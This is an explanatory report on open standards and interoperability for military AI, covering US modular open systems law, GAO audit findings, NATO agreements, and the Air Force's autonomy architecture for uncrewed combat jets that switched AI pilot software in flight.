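# Open standards and interoperability for military AI platforms: whether common protocols reduce or concentrate risk

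## What do open standards, interoperability and shared platforms mean in military AI?

Modern armed forces depend on sensors, weapons and software that many companies built at different times. Interoperability is the ability of these systems to exchange information and act on it correctly. Armed forces pursue it in two main ways. They can adopt open standards, which are published specifications that any supplier may implement, so that different products fit together. They can also move many users onto a shared platform, a single running software system on which units, services or even allied countries work. Artificial intelligence increases demand for both, because a model that picks out vehicles in drone video is of little use unless it can receive the video and send its findings to someone.

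Suppose a brigade buys a radar, a drone, a map display and an AI model from four suppliers. The radar detects a moving object and sends a target report, a short message with a position, a time and a guess at what the object is. The drone should then fly over and film the object, the AI model should identify it, and the display should show the result to an officer. But each supplier designed its own message format. The radar gives a bearing and a distance from itself, the drone needs latitude and longitude, and the display needs a map grid reference. The AI model outputs a box on a video frame, which someone must combine with the drone's position and camera angle to locate the object on the ground. The four products cannot exchange target reports until an engineer writes translators, small programs that convert one supplier's messages into another's.

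Connecting every pair of products takes six translators for four products and 190 for twenty (in general, n products make n(n − 1)/2 pairs). Few forces need to connect every pair, but the number of translators still grows faster than the number of products, and a supplier who changes its message format breaks every translator attached to its product. If all twenty suppliers use one common format, each needs only one adapter, but a mistake in that format reaches all twenty.

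Congress has also explored keeping the different messages and generating the translators automatically. A 2021 law, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions*, ordered demonstrations of a translation tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Officials had to judge, among other things, whether such tools remove the need to adhere strictly to common standards.

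### Modules, interfaces and architectures

A module is a part that does a defined job and can be replaced without rebuilding the rest. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines a modular system as one that can run without another specific weapon system or component running at the same time, communicate across its boundaries, and function as a unit that users can separate and recombine with others. The brigade's AI model meets this definition if soldiers can disconnect it from one drone's video and run it on another's, but not if it works only inside the drone maker's own ground station.

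An interface is the agreed point where two components connect, together with the messages or signals that pass there. The statutory list of interfaces includes electrical, mechanical, optical and fluid connections as well as data and software. One hardware example is CMOSS, a set of standards for plug-in electronic cards. The Defense Standardization Program Office's *New MOSA-Enabling Standard in ASSIST* (2025) reports its addition to the US military's catalogue. In software, an interface is usually called an application programming interface (API), meaning the set of requests that one program will accept from another. A protocol is the set of rules for an exchange across an interface, such as which side sends first, how the receiver confirms a message, and what happens if a message goes missing.

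Command and control (C2) is the work commanders do to see a situation, decide and give orders. The term also covers the software they use to do it, such as the brigade's map display. "Platform" has two meanings. Soldiers use it for an aircraft, ship or vehicle that carries equipment, and it has the same meaning in the statutory term "major system platform". In "shared platform", it means software.

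A reference architecture is a template that specifies which modules a system has and how they connect, whereas an interface covers a single connection. The Department of Defense's *Reference Architecture Description* (2010) lists five elements of such a template: a statement of purpose, a set of principles, the technical standards that designers must follow, reusable patterns that show how parts relate, and a vocabulary. In *Digital Modularity* (2024), Jennifer Swanson, an Army official responsible for data and software, compared the idea to planning a housing development. Reference architectures are the blueprints and zoning rules, which leave builders free to choose materials and layouts. Open APIs are the standard electrical sockets. A reference implementation, one complete system that follows the template, is the model home that buyers can walk through.

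### Connection, format and meaning

Swanson takes her definition of interoperability from a standard engineering dictionary. It requires that systems be able to exchange information and use it. Using the information is harder, and it helps to separate three levels.

A radar and a display can interoperate at three levels. They are connected when the radar's message reaches the display, which requires the radios to share a frequency, the networks to join and the encryption keys to match. They share a format when the display can split the message into its fields and find a number where the latitude should be. They share meaning when each field refers to the same thing in both systems.

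A report might give an object's height as 650 metres, its status as "hostile" and the confidence of the identification as 0.9. The radar supplier measures height above sea level, so if the ground is at 600 metres, the object is 50 metres up. A drone whose software treats the figure as height above ground will look 600 metres too high. In one system, "hostile" may record an officer's judgement, while in another, software applies it to anything that resembles a vehicle on a list. Such reports all arrive and pass a format check, even when the receiving system interprets them wrongly.

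Operators quickly notice a lost connection, and a badly formed message usually produces an error. Differences in how systems interpret a message are harder to catch, because the symbol on screen can look normal even when it is in the wrong place or carries the wrong authority.

AI models make this worse, since their outputs can change meaning while the interface stays the same. Suppose nine in ten of the reports that a model scores at 0.9 are correct, but only six in ten are after the supplier retrains it. The score is still a number between 0 and 1, and the display still highlights everything above 0.85, so the officer sees far more false targets with no sign that anything has changed. Neither an open standard for the message nor an automatic translator would detect the change. Someone has to define what the score means and test each new model against that definition.

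A system's ontology is its formal list of categories, definitions and relations. It might state what counts as a threat, or when a unit is ready. The 2021 law treats format and meaning as separate deliverables. Congress told the department to require contractors to provide both a machine-readable description of how values validly pass between components and documentation explaining the function of individual fields. The law gives "tracking and targeting data" as an example of what modules exchange. Such documentation lets an engineer spot the mismatch over height, but commanders and lawyers would still have to settle whether two countries mean the same thing by "hostile".

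### What "open" can mean

Suppliers and officials use "open" for arrangements that leave a buyer in quite different positions.

| Arrangement | Who may build to it | Who controls changes | Can the buyer read the code behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | Any supplier | Usually a consortium or standards body | Only if the supplier allows it |
| Open-source software | Anyone who accepts the licence | The maintainers, though users may alter their own copy | Yes |
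| Government-owned interface | Suppliers whom the government admits | The government | Only if the contract provides for it |
| Proprietary product with a documented interface | Customers and partners, on the owner's terms | The owner | Usually not |

*Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA)*, from the US Navy's aviation procurement command, NAVAIR, describes several open standards for aircraft and sensors that the US services support. Government, industry and universities jointly wrote the FACE standard for avionics software. Open Mission Systems (OMS) specifies how software services and hardware subsystems exchange data, and leaves their internal design to suppliers. The Navy developed HOST, a standard for embedded computers, in-house. HOST shows that the rows of the table can overlap, since a government can sponsor a standard and still publish it for everyone.

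The government can also control an interface without controlling the product. According to NAVAIR, the 2021 law gives the government "government purpose rights" in certain interfaces, including some that a company developed entirely at its own expense. Broadly, officials may use such an interface and share it with other contractors for government work, while the company keeps its commercial rights and can keep the program behind the interface secret.

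A documented interface can still hide a product that nobody else can replace. Swanson, writing from inside the Army, warns that open APIs are a critical first step but insufficient on their own, because many products that advertise them have "proprietary and tightly coupled implementations" underneath. Tight coupling means parts rely on each other's internal details. For instance, the brigade's map display might accept target reports through a published API, while its alert function reads directly from a database that only the same company's AI model fills. A rival model could then connect and send valid reports without triggering any alerts.

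Such a product lacks what Swanson calls interchangeability, the ability to substitute one component for another without disturbing the rest. It can still be interoperable, since the rival model and the display exchange information, but the brigade cannot drop the original supplier. Engineers and buyers call this vendor lock-in, which means depending on a supplier because switching costs too much or takes too long. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, from Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the department frequently develops weapon systems that only one contractor can update or maintain.

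### The American legal definition and NATO's agreements

Congress addressed lock-in by requiring US weapon systems to be built from replaceable modules joined by standard interfaces, known as the modular open systems approach (MOSA). Section 4401 of the U.S. Code defines MOSA as both a business and a technical strategy. A program must have a modular design with modular interfaces between its major parts, and an architecture that lets the department add, remove or replace major components during the system's life. It must also follow the statutory rules on technical data, which govern who may use and share design information. Officials must verify that each interface either complies with widely supported, consensus-based standards, where suitable ones exist, or is delivered with the machine-readable description and explanatory documents that the 2021 law specifies.

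The duty covers major programs that passed one of two early approval points, Milestone A or Milestone B, after 1 January 2019. The 2021 law extended it to other defense acquisition programs. In both cases it applies "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves program managers considerable discretion.

Because there are two ways to pass, a program can satisfy the definition without using an open standard. Congress moved further away from requiring open standards in December 2025, when it removed a separate requirement that the military departments build commercial and consensus-based standards into major interfaces as far as practicable. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*, instead requires them to define those interfaces adequately and obtain the documentation that a third party needs to integrate its own modules. Greenberg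 Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm analysis, reports that the drafters wanted to "streamline and simplify" the approach. The same act left the definition of MOSA in place, so consensus standards remain one way to pass verification. In a guidebook that predates the change, the Department of Defense (2025) also lists them among its five "pillars" of MOSA, along with certification that a product conforms to the standards claimed for it.

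"Open" in this law does not always mean public. Contractors' interfaces go into government repositories. Officials give authorized companies access, but those companies may not share the material without permission, so other suppliers may never see it. Since December 2024, Congress has separately required the department to publish the standards it uses to implement MOSA in contracts, though a service can ask the Secretary of Defense to withhold them for a particular contract.

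NATO has worked on the same problem for far longer, and among sovereign states. Its standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, go back to the 1950s and range from ammunition to message formats. Each country that ratifies one implements it with its own equipment and can choose its own suppliers.

### Four things that users can share

Standards and platforms both give users something in common, which can be an interface, the meaning of the data, the software, or the supplier who runs it. The risk depends on which of these they share.

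If two brigades share only the interface, their displays accept the same target report but run separately written code, so a bug in one display leaves the other working. Both brigades still share the specification's weaknesses, such as a missing field for the age of a reported position.

If two brigades share meaning, they also adopt one ontology, so "hostile" has the same definition in both headquarters. This removes a source of dangerous confusion but spreads any bad definition. If the agreed wording lets software apply the label without a person's confirmation, officers in both brigades will receive labels that nobody checked.

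Two brigades share software when they run the same program. If they install it on separate servers under separate administrators, a break-in at one does not give access to the other, but any flaw in the code exists in both places. Brigades can share software without knowing it when competing suppliers have built the same open-source component into their products.

Two brigades share a supplier when one company hosts, updates or licenses the systems they use. A contract dispute, a bankruptcy or an order from the company's home government can then affect both brigades, even if the company sold them different programs that cannot exchange messages. In that case, the brigades depend on the same company without gaining interoperability.

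An open standard on its own gives users a common interface and sometimes a common meaning. A shared platform usually brings all four together, as with the Maven Smart System, the software from the American company Palantir that US commands and NATO use. Some designs fall in between. Swanson describes an Army business system that will replace five older ones and that keeps its underlying platform separate from an "agility layer", where other companies' applications connect through open APIs. The Army can swap an application in that layer fairly easily, but replacing the platform would disturb every application that runs on it.

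## Why do militaries want common open standards, and have they delivered?

Supporters of open standards expect fewer custom connections, competition for each module, faster upgrades, easier work with allies, and systems that outsiders can inspect. Each benefit depends on its own assumptions, and a program can gain one without the others. For example, a missile that will never receive an upgrade may still need target data from an ally's radar.

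### Fewer custom connections

The advantage of a common interface over pairwise translators grows with the number of systems. Connecting 10 systems takes 45 translators or 10 adapters to a common interface, while connecting 30 takes 435 translators or 30 adapters.

| Systems | Translators if every pair connects | Translators if one pair in five connects | Adapters to a common interface |
|---|---|---|---|
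| 10 | 45 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 87 | 30 |

The larger figures apply only if every pair of systems needs a link. If only one pair in five does, ten systems need just nine translators, and a common interface saves nothing. With thirty systems, it still saves a lot. The calculation also depends on an adapter costing about as much as a translator, and on the common format carrying everything any two systems need to exchange.

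It also leaves out the cost of the common part. Someone has to write the specification and test products against it. Where messages pass through a central hub, someone has to run and patch the hub software for as long as anyone relies on it. If all this costs as much as H translators, the common interface for n systems is cheaper only if n + H is less than the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, so H must be less than n(n − 3)/2. For ten systems the limit is the cost of 35 translators, which a hub with a permanent engineering staff could plausibly exceed. For thirty systems it is 405.

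### Competition for each module

*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) treats a replaceable module as an option, a right to switch to something better without any obligation to do so. The option's value depends on how much results vary between design attempts, how much each attempt costs, and how "visible" the module is, which roughly means how much of the rest of the system must change along with it. Modularity is worthwhile only if the combined net option value of all the modules exceeds the cost of creating the modular architecture, which is not always the case.

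*The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, by the same two scholars, defines Q(k) as the expected quality of the best of k parallel attempts. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. Suppose that AI models for spotting vehicles find 80 in every 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An army that picks the best of five should get one that finds about 86, and the best of ten should find about 88.

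The gains from additional attempts shrink quickly. If one standard deviation of quality is worth $10 million to the army and each attempt costs $2 million, a second attempt adds about $5.6 million of value, a third $2.8 million and a fourth $1.8 million. The fourth adds less than it costs, so the army should pay for three.

An army can also hold a competition between complete systems, but modules let it combine the best version of each part. Suppose a system's quality is the sum of the qualities of its four modules, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 2, so the better of two complete systems is on average 1.13 above the mean. A buyer who can choose the better of two versions of every module gets an average of 4 × 0.56, or about 2.26, above the mean. The interfaces that make this possible are therefore worth the extra 1.13, and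 the army should not adopt them if their cost and the performance lost by using them together outweigh that gain.

Open standards usually involve some loss of performance. According to *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, closed systems can optimise performance within one family of platforms, but adding other manufacturers' products becomes harder and more expensive.

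The other assumptions may not hold when the module is an AI model. The buyer must be able to tell which attempt is best, but the model that performs best on test footage may not perform best in the next war. The attempts must also be independent. If five suppliers all adapt the same open model, and that shared origin accounts for three quarters of the variation in quality, the advantage of choosing the best of five falls from 1.16 to 0.58. Finally, five suppliers must enter, and they will do so only if they expect to recover the cost of bidding.

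Some American programs are counting on this kind of competition. Space Force officials told GAO that common communication interfaces on their new satellite constellations make it easier for new companies to compete each time the service replaces a batch of satellites. The Army reached a similar view after its aviation office calculated that the service could not afford its planned fleet unless upkeep became cheaper. Upkeep was expensive partly because each proprietary system needed unique parts that were hard to buy competitively. The Army then made the quality of the modular design a criterion for choosing who would develop its new assault aircraft.

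### Faster upgrades

Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70 percent of its lifetime cost, according to GAO, so a design that costs slightly more to develop can save money overall if it makes later changes cheaper. AI makes this more important, since a supplier may retrain a model several times a year while the aircraft carrying it stays in service for decades.

The US Navy and Air Force are adapting the same Navy missile for attacking radars, but only the Air Force is using a modular open design, which happens to make the programs close to a controlled comparison. Navy officials left an open design out of their extended-range version because they judged that they lacked the money and time, and they could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force's version, the Stand-in Attack Weapon, modifies the Navy's new design. Its managers first proposed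 only repackaging the missile to fit inside an F-35A. Air Force leaders rejected this because they thought every later upgrade would mean adapting new parts to a proprietary design. They required an open standard for air-launched weapons, known as WOSA, and obtained funds for it. When GAO reported in January 2025, program officials could only forecast the results. They expected development to take longer and cost more, and later changes to cost much less.

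### Allies and outside inspectors

Common standards let each government in a coalition keep buying from its own industry, which is also the appeal of NATO's standardisation agreements. RUSI's researchers expect this to matter more as coalition operations become more important. But a shared message format does not settle which secrets one government will release to another, or who holds the encryption keys.

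Open standards allow only limited inspection. If the messages at an interface are public, a laboratory or an allied government can feed a module recorded data and check its answers without the supplier's help. The tester can learn what the module does in the cases tried, but not why, because the model behind the interface can stay secret. Program officials also warned GAO that publishing interfaces may help adversaries find weaknesses in them.

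### AI agents and drone swarms

Todd Krokowski's *Stove-Piped Systems Will Strangle Advanced AI in the Cradle* (2025) combines several of these benefits into an argument specific to AI. Its example is an imagined war in which Chinese swarms of AI-controlled air and sea drones converge on an American base in the western Pacific. The defenders' phones run the Tactical Assault Kit, a shared-map app that Krokowski helped create. AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal partly by directing other software, would run pattern-finding models on sensor data to detect the swarms far out to sea, and use language models to predict the drones' weapons and tactics. They would then combine the results on the defenders' phones and suggest who should shoot at what, and with which weapon.

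Krokowski argues that in closed systems, each model might do its own job well, but people would have to transfer its findings to the next model by hand and might not have time.

The bottleneck is plausible, but the article describes a scenario, not a trial, and doesn't measure how long the manual steps take. Krokowski also has a stake in the answer, as a director at the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton who leads work on the next generation of the same app. The scenario shows that speed requires integration, but not that integration requires open standards. The attacking drones coordinate well, and nothing in the story suggests that their designers used open standards. A closed suite might defend the base just as quickly if one supplier made everything on it. Krokowski's better point is that no supplier does, because a layered defence needs sensors and weapons from several companies.

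Agents would need shared definitions as well as a connection. If two models use "hostile" differently, an agent will pass on the resulting error at machine speed. The slow manual step that Krokowski wants to remove gives a person a chance to notice the error.

### Two standards from The Open Group

The Open Group, an industry consortium, hosts two of the most prominent American standards. One, the Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE), divides aircraft software into five segments: the operating system, the handling of inputs and outputs, services specific to one aircraft, a transport layer that moves data between programs, and the portable components that do the mission work. A vehicle-spotting program written as a portable component gets position data through the transport layer and never deals directly with the aircraft's wiring. To move the program to a different aircraft, engineers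 replace the aircraft-specific software underneath and leave the component largely unchanged.

FACE also has a data model, in which developers record what each value means, including its units and frame of reference. If one component reports height above sea level and another expects height above ground, the mismatch should show up during development. Testers check that a component keeps to the interfaces, and The Open Group certifies those that pass. Certification does not cover how well a component does its job, so a program that mistakes tractors for tanks could still be certified.

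The Sensor Open Systems Architecture (SOSA) does similar work for radars, cameras, radios and electronic warfare equipment. The SOSA Consortium published the first full version of its technical standard in 2021. The standard specifies the functions inside a sensor and the physical details of plug-in cards, down to the connectors, so that one company's processor card fits another company's chassis. This is useful for AI because the processors that run recognition models become outdated quickly, and an army can replace the card while keeping the antenna, cabling and cooling.

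Both standards have gained users, but it is much harder to establish whether they have saved money. When GAO asked for studies of the costs and benefits of modular open designs in general, officials offered two documents. A consultant's analysis for the Army's aviation office generally supported savings, but nobody had validated it. The other document came from a graduate program. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office also pointed to upgrades of the P-8A patrol aircraft and of submarine combat systems as cases where open designs had saved money.

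### The record in twenty American programs

Congress requires every large weapon program to address the modular open systems approach (MOSA). Under Section 4402, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*, a major program cannot enter full development until the responsible official finds in writing either that the program has clearly defined interfaces and the government has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights in them, or that a modular open approach is not practicable. A program that uses the approach must also explain in its acquisition strategy which components it expects to add, remove or replace later.

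GAO selected nine major programs that had entered development after the duty took effect in 2019, or were about to, and eleven faster prototyping and fielding programs, up to three from each service. Fourteen of the twenty, including all six Army programs, reported using MOSA to some extent. These were five of the nine major programs and nine of the eleven faster ones. The sample was not random, and the extent of use ranged widely, from an aircraft designed for competitive upgrades throughout its life to systems that use open interfaces mainly to connect with others.

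None of the twenty programs could show a formal cost-benefit analysis, whether or not they had adopted MOSA. The department's policy did not require one, and officials knew of no accepted method for doing it. Program managers mostly considered the cost and time of development, for which they are responsible, rather than the decades of upkeep that follow. When a program adopted MOSA despite these concerns, it was sometimes because a senior leader had insisted, as with the Air Force missile.

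The auditors also found little coordination between programs. Only two of nine offices that oversee groups of programs had a formal process for spotting modules that several programs could share. Service officials said they had too little staff time to review the MOSA parts of program documents and left the task to subordinates. The department had not finished the contracting regulations required by laws of 2011, 2016 and 2021, although it began work on them in 2012.

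Since then the guidance has improved more than the analysis. By August 2026, GAO had closed three of its fourteen recommendations, all three about guidance documents. In June 2026 a department representative told the auditors that the department was not pursuing a method for estimating MOSA's costs. It also planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy and to rely on senior leaders to make clear that every program should use the approach. Relying on senior leaders worked for the Air Force missile, but it depends on those leaders staying interested and in office. In an early example from the Army, *Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Dan Driscoll, the outgoing Army secretary, ordered modular, standards-based interfaces across the service's acquisition programs. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems,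 Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force has published a reference architecture for the autonomy software of uncrewed aircraft.

### Europe adopts without a mandate

Unlike in the United States, no large program or defence ministry in Europe requires MOSA, according to *Open architectures embraced in European defense circles*, a Military Embedded Systems trade report from the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026. European companies that assemble military systems still design with modularity in mind and buy equipment that follows SOSA. The reporter spoke to MOSA's proponents, so this account may be too optimistic.

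European firms may see a commercial reason to use the standard even when no law requires it, because they avoid the expense of writing their own and can sell into a larger market. But they then have to build to a specification shaped mainly by the American armed services and their suppliers, whose priorities may differ from theirs.

### Objections and replies

Cost can put programs off open designs, as it did with the B-52 bomber's new radar. The Air Force planned a modular open design, expecting it to accept new technology until 2050 and beyond. The program was then told to save money by using an existing radar, already in production for other aircraft. Opening up that radar's design would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million, and officials dropped the idea. They also feared it would cause delay, but the program fell ten months behind anyway because of test failures and other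 problems.

Upkeep costs far more than development on average, which is the usual argument for open standards, but that does not settle whether they are worth the cost in a particular program. The Space Force declined to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA) on a weather program of two satellites because upgrading a satellite after launch would cost too much. In Clark and Baldwin's terms, the option to upgrade was worth nothing because nobody could exercise it. Pentagon engineers answered that other satellite programs might reuse the components, but no single program manager has much reason to pay for that benefit. Retrofitting a closed system is often not worth the cost, while using open standards in a new design with a long life and fast-changing parts usually makes more sense. The department has not done the analysis needed to tell which programs would benefit.

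The criticism that programs comply only on paper is harder to answer. Only four of the fourteen programs that reported using MOSA named the minimum set of major components in their requests for proposals, as the law requires of major programs. The Navy's Constellation frigate program described general aims, such as reusability, without identifying the components. Supporters reply that better tools help, and the experience of the Air Force's weapons office is good evidence for this. The office issued ready-made contract language and tools for checking interfaces along with its standard, and Navy weapon programs have since received bids from companies that adopted the standard without being asked.

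Standards bodies are also slow. The FACE consortium published edition 3.0 of its standard in 2017 and edition 3.1 in 2020, and AI suppliers may go through several generations of models in three years. Programs do not have to wait for a new edition, because the legal definition of MOSA also accepts a documented interface. Slowness also has a benefit, because suppliers will invest in building to a specification only if they expect it to last. It makes sense to standardise things that rarely change, such as position, time and identity, and to let the descriptions of AI outputs change faster under version control.

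Critics also question how common these standards can be when there are so many. American programs can choose among FACE, SOSA, HOST, Open Mission Systems and the Air Force's weapons standard, among others. Some of these cover different things, since FACE governs aircraft software and SOSA governs sensors. Standards that do compete can still save work. Suppose that thirty systems split evenly among five standards, and engineers build a gateway between each pair of standards. That takes 30 adapters and 10 gateways, far fewer than the 435 translators needed to connect every pair of systems directly. However, a gateway has to drop or guess any field that exists in only one of its two standards, so some meaning is lost. Using several standards also adds expense, because many consortia charge for access. Officials told GAO that no service had a process for buying such licences centrally, which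 is hardest on small programs.

The last objection comes from suppliers, who have the most to lose because an open interface lets rivals replace them. When the department drafted its regulations, industry groups complained that it wanted more data rights than it needed. They have also had some success in Congress. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that negotiators removed "right to repair" provisions after manufacturers raised concerns about their intellectual property. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, lists stronger government data rights among the other provisions dropped. The suppliers' argument is reasonable, because a company that cannot protect an invention has less reason to pay for it. But rights in an interface need not extend to the software behind it. The congressional negotiators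 blamed the department itself for failing to plan for technical data early in its programs.

The dispute continues in the next defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data, and Defense Daily reports that it would make government-purpose rights the default. The wording Defense Daily quotes covers data that contractors deliver for noncommercial products, so it would not help a program that never ordered the interface documents or one that buys its AI as a commercial product. Field notes that the December 2025 act made commercial buying the department's starting point.

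## How does a common interface let one aircraft fly with different AI software?

The US Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside its crewed fighters. It buys the jets and the software that pilots them under separate contracts, so that it can change one without replacing the other. This works only if every jet and every software package connect in the same way. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a template owned by the Air Force, specifies that connection.

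A U.S. Air Force (2024) briefing presents such templates as a way to bring together dozens of open standards that program offices and industry groups had developed over more than twenty years while having little contact with each other.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

A-GRA divides a jet's software into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safely in the air, from take-off to landing. Mission autonomy takes a pilot's general instructions and works out how to follow them, for example by planning a patrol or an interception. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit experiments with the jets, describes mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

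The company that builds the aircraft also builds its flight autonomy, while any approved supplier can provide the mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, also makes the aircraft maker responsible for integrating the mission software.

Engineers separate flight software from mission software mainly because of airworthiness, the formal judgement that an aircraft is safe to fly. If one program did both jobs, a change to the way it chose targets could use up processor time that the landing routine needs, so engineers would have to test landings again. They usually run the two on different processors, or in protected sections of one processor, and allow only a fixed set of messages between them. The flight software can then reject a request that exceeds the aircraft's limits, and if the mission software crashes, the aircraft can still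 fly home. When the Air Force published A-GRA, its Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promised rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness".

This assurance covers only airworthiness. If the mission software misidentifies an airliner as a bomber, it may still request a turn, climb and speed that are all within limits, and the flight software will accept them. An update can therefore make the aircraft more dangerous without affecting its airworthiness, so someone has to test the mission software's decisions separately.

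Changing the mission software does not help when the fault is in the flight software. In April 2026 a prototype from General Atomics, one of the two companies building the first jets, crashed during a test in California. The company blamed "an autopilot miscalculation" of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that test flights of that type stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix.

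The two parts also cannot be fully independent because of weight and balance. An air-to-air missile weighs roughly 150 kilograms, so when a jet fires one, the flight software needs the aircraft's updated weight immediately.

### The message standard

The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) is the U.S. Air Force's standard for messages between sensors, vehicles and software. The service's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* lists autonomy among the areas whose architectures draw on the standard. The Air Force released version 2.5 on 22 January 2026 and put the full documentation online in its *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026).

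The core of the standard is a schema, a formal file that defines each message, its fields and the values they may hold. Software can check incoming messages against the schema. A separate document defines interaction patterns, which govern the order of an exchange, such as what reply a command should receive. The schema covers air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, far more than any one aircraft needs, so each program builds a smaller program schema from the message sets relevant to it.

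UCI does not prescribe an encoding (how a message becomes bits) or a transport (how those bits travel). For example, a latitude takes about 30 characters as labelled text but eight bytes in binary. A ground network can carry the text, which engineers find easier to read, but a jet with a weak radio link needs the binary. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* reports that programs have sent UCI messages in several industry formats. Two programs with different encodings need a gateway between them, but the gateway loses no information because both sides use the same fields.

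A more serious problem is that a jet and a software package can both follow UCI but use different subsets of its messages. If the jet's program schema includes messages for patrols and tracks but not jamming, a package that also needs a jamming message cannot do its full job on that jet. Many fields are also optional, so one supplier may leave out a time limit that another supplier's software relies on.

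The laboratory acknowledges these limits in its guide to Open Mission Systems, the related standard that uses UCI messages inside aircraft. It promises "Plug and Talk" rather than plug and play, and warns that systems engineering is still necessary. In its example, engineers add target-recognition software to an aircraft that already follows the standard. The new software reads images, video and tracks from the existing sensors without changes to the sensors or the software that controls the vehicle. But engineers still have to rebuild the recognition program with a supplied software layer, and adjust the operator's screen and the health-monitoring service to handle its results.

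A general interface may also reduce performance. RAND's *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study* explored this trade-off using examples from missile defence, electronic warfare and systems that protect vehicles from incoming rounds, all of which must react very quickly. A-GRA avoids part of the problem by leaving the fastest control loops, which keep the aircraft stable, in the manufacturer's flight software.

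### One order, from the pilot to the jet and back

Suppose the pilot of an F-22 fighter wants an uncrewed jet to patrol an area to the north and report any aircraft there. A simplified version of the exchange might go as follows, with each message described by its function.

1. The pilot draws the area on a tablet and selects "patrol". The tablet creates a tasking message with an identifier, the corners of the area, an altitude band and an end time.
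2. The radio link carries the message to the jet, where a computer decodes it and checks it against the schema. A message that lacks a required field fails the check. A message with the corners of the wrong area passes.
3. The mission software compares the task with the aircraft's latest status message, which gives its position and fuel, and replies that it accepts or rejects the task.
4. The mission software plans a route and asks the flight software for the first leg, giving a point, an altitude and a speed.
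5. The flight software checks that request against the aircraft's limits, steers the jet, and keeps reporting position, speed, fuel and faults.
6. The radar detects an object and sends a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and movement. The mission software chooses whether to move closer and forwards the track to the pilot's tablet.
7. At the end time, the mission software reports that the task with that identifier is complete.

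Pilots have already directed uncrewed jets in roughly this way. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a CCA prototype in flight.

If the Air Force loads a different mission package, the pilot's tablet and the flight software still use the same messages, but the aircraft may fly a different route or differ in whether it approaches an unknown aircraft. One package might report every radar contact to the pilot and another only those it rates as threats, and both would comply with the standard. A pilot used to the first package could wrongly take silence from the second to mean that there are no contacts, so pilots need to train with each package.

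### What the flights tested

Anduril, the other company building the first jets, switched AI software in flight on its prototype, the YFQ-44A, on 24 February 2026. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind, a mission package from the software company Shield AI, took over and completed a series of scripted tasks. Anduril's own package, Lattice, then repeated the same test points before the aircraft landed. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports Shield AI's statement that Hivemind completed every test point, including updates to the mission in flight.

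The demonstration shows that A-GRA lets one jet carry two software packages and pass control between them. It was also a good design for comparing the packages, because the aircraft, day and tasks were the same, but Anduril reported only that both completed the tasks, not how well.

Anduril and Shield AI had worked together for several months and run many simulations before the flight, so it doesn't show that a new package is quick to install. Jason Levin, Anduril's head of engineering, called integrating separately developed autonomy a "significant technical endeavor" and credited the early adoption of the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* with speeding it up. A-GRA advertises swaps between platforms in "hours rather than months".

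The best supporting figure comes from a laboratory, where replacing an operator's interface used to take four months and now takes under five hours, according to an Air Force colonel cited in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025). An operator's interface is much simpler to replace than the software that flies a mission.

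Other flights have tested A-GRA with different companies' products. Also in February, General Atomics's YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a mission package from Collins Aerospace, and carried out commands from an operator on the ground for over four hours. That is better evidence of a reliable connection than a short demonstration, although it involved only one package. Northrop Grumman then used Talon IQ, a test aircraft, to fly patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres with Hivemind before switching back to its own software, Prism. The Air Force also says that Sidekick and Hivemind have flown on prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril. These flights make it unlikely that the interface suits only one manufacturer.

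The test flights do not show how well the packages would perform in combat. The aircraft were prototypes that flew set test points, while an opponent in a war would jam their radios and try to deceive their sensors. Most of the details come from companies that were competing for contracts. The February flight showed that switching packages was possible, but it did not compare two candidates for the same order, because the Air Force was not then considering Lattice for the first batch of jets. It was also an easy test for Lattice, which flew on its own maker's aircraft.

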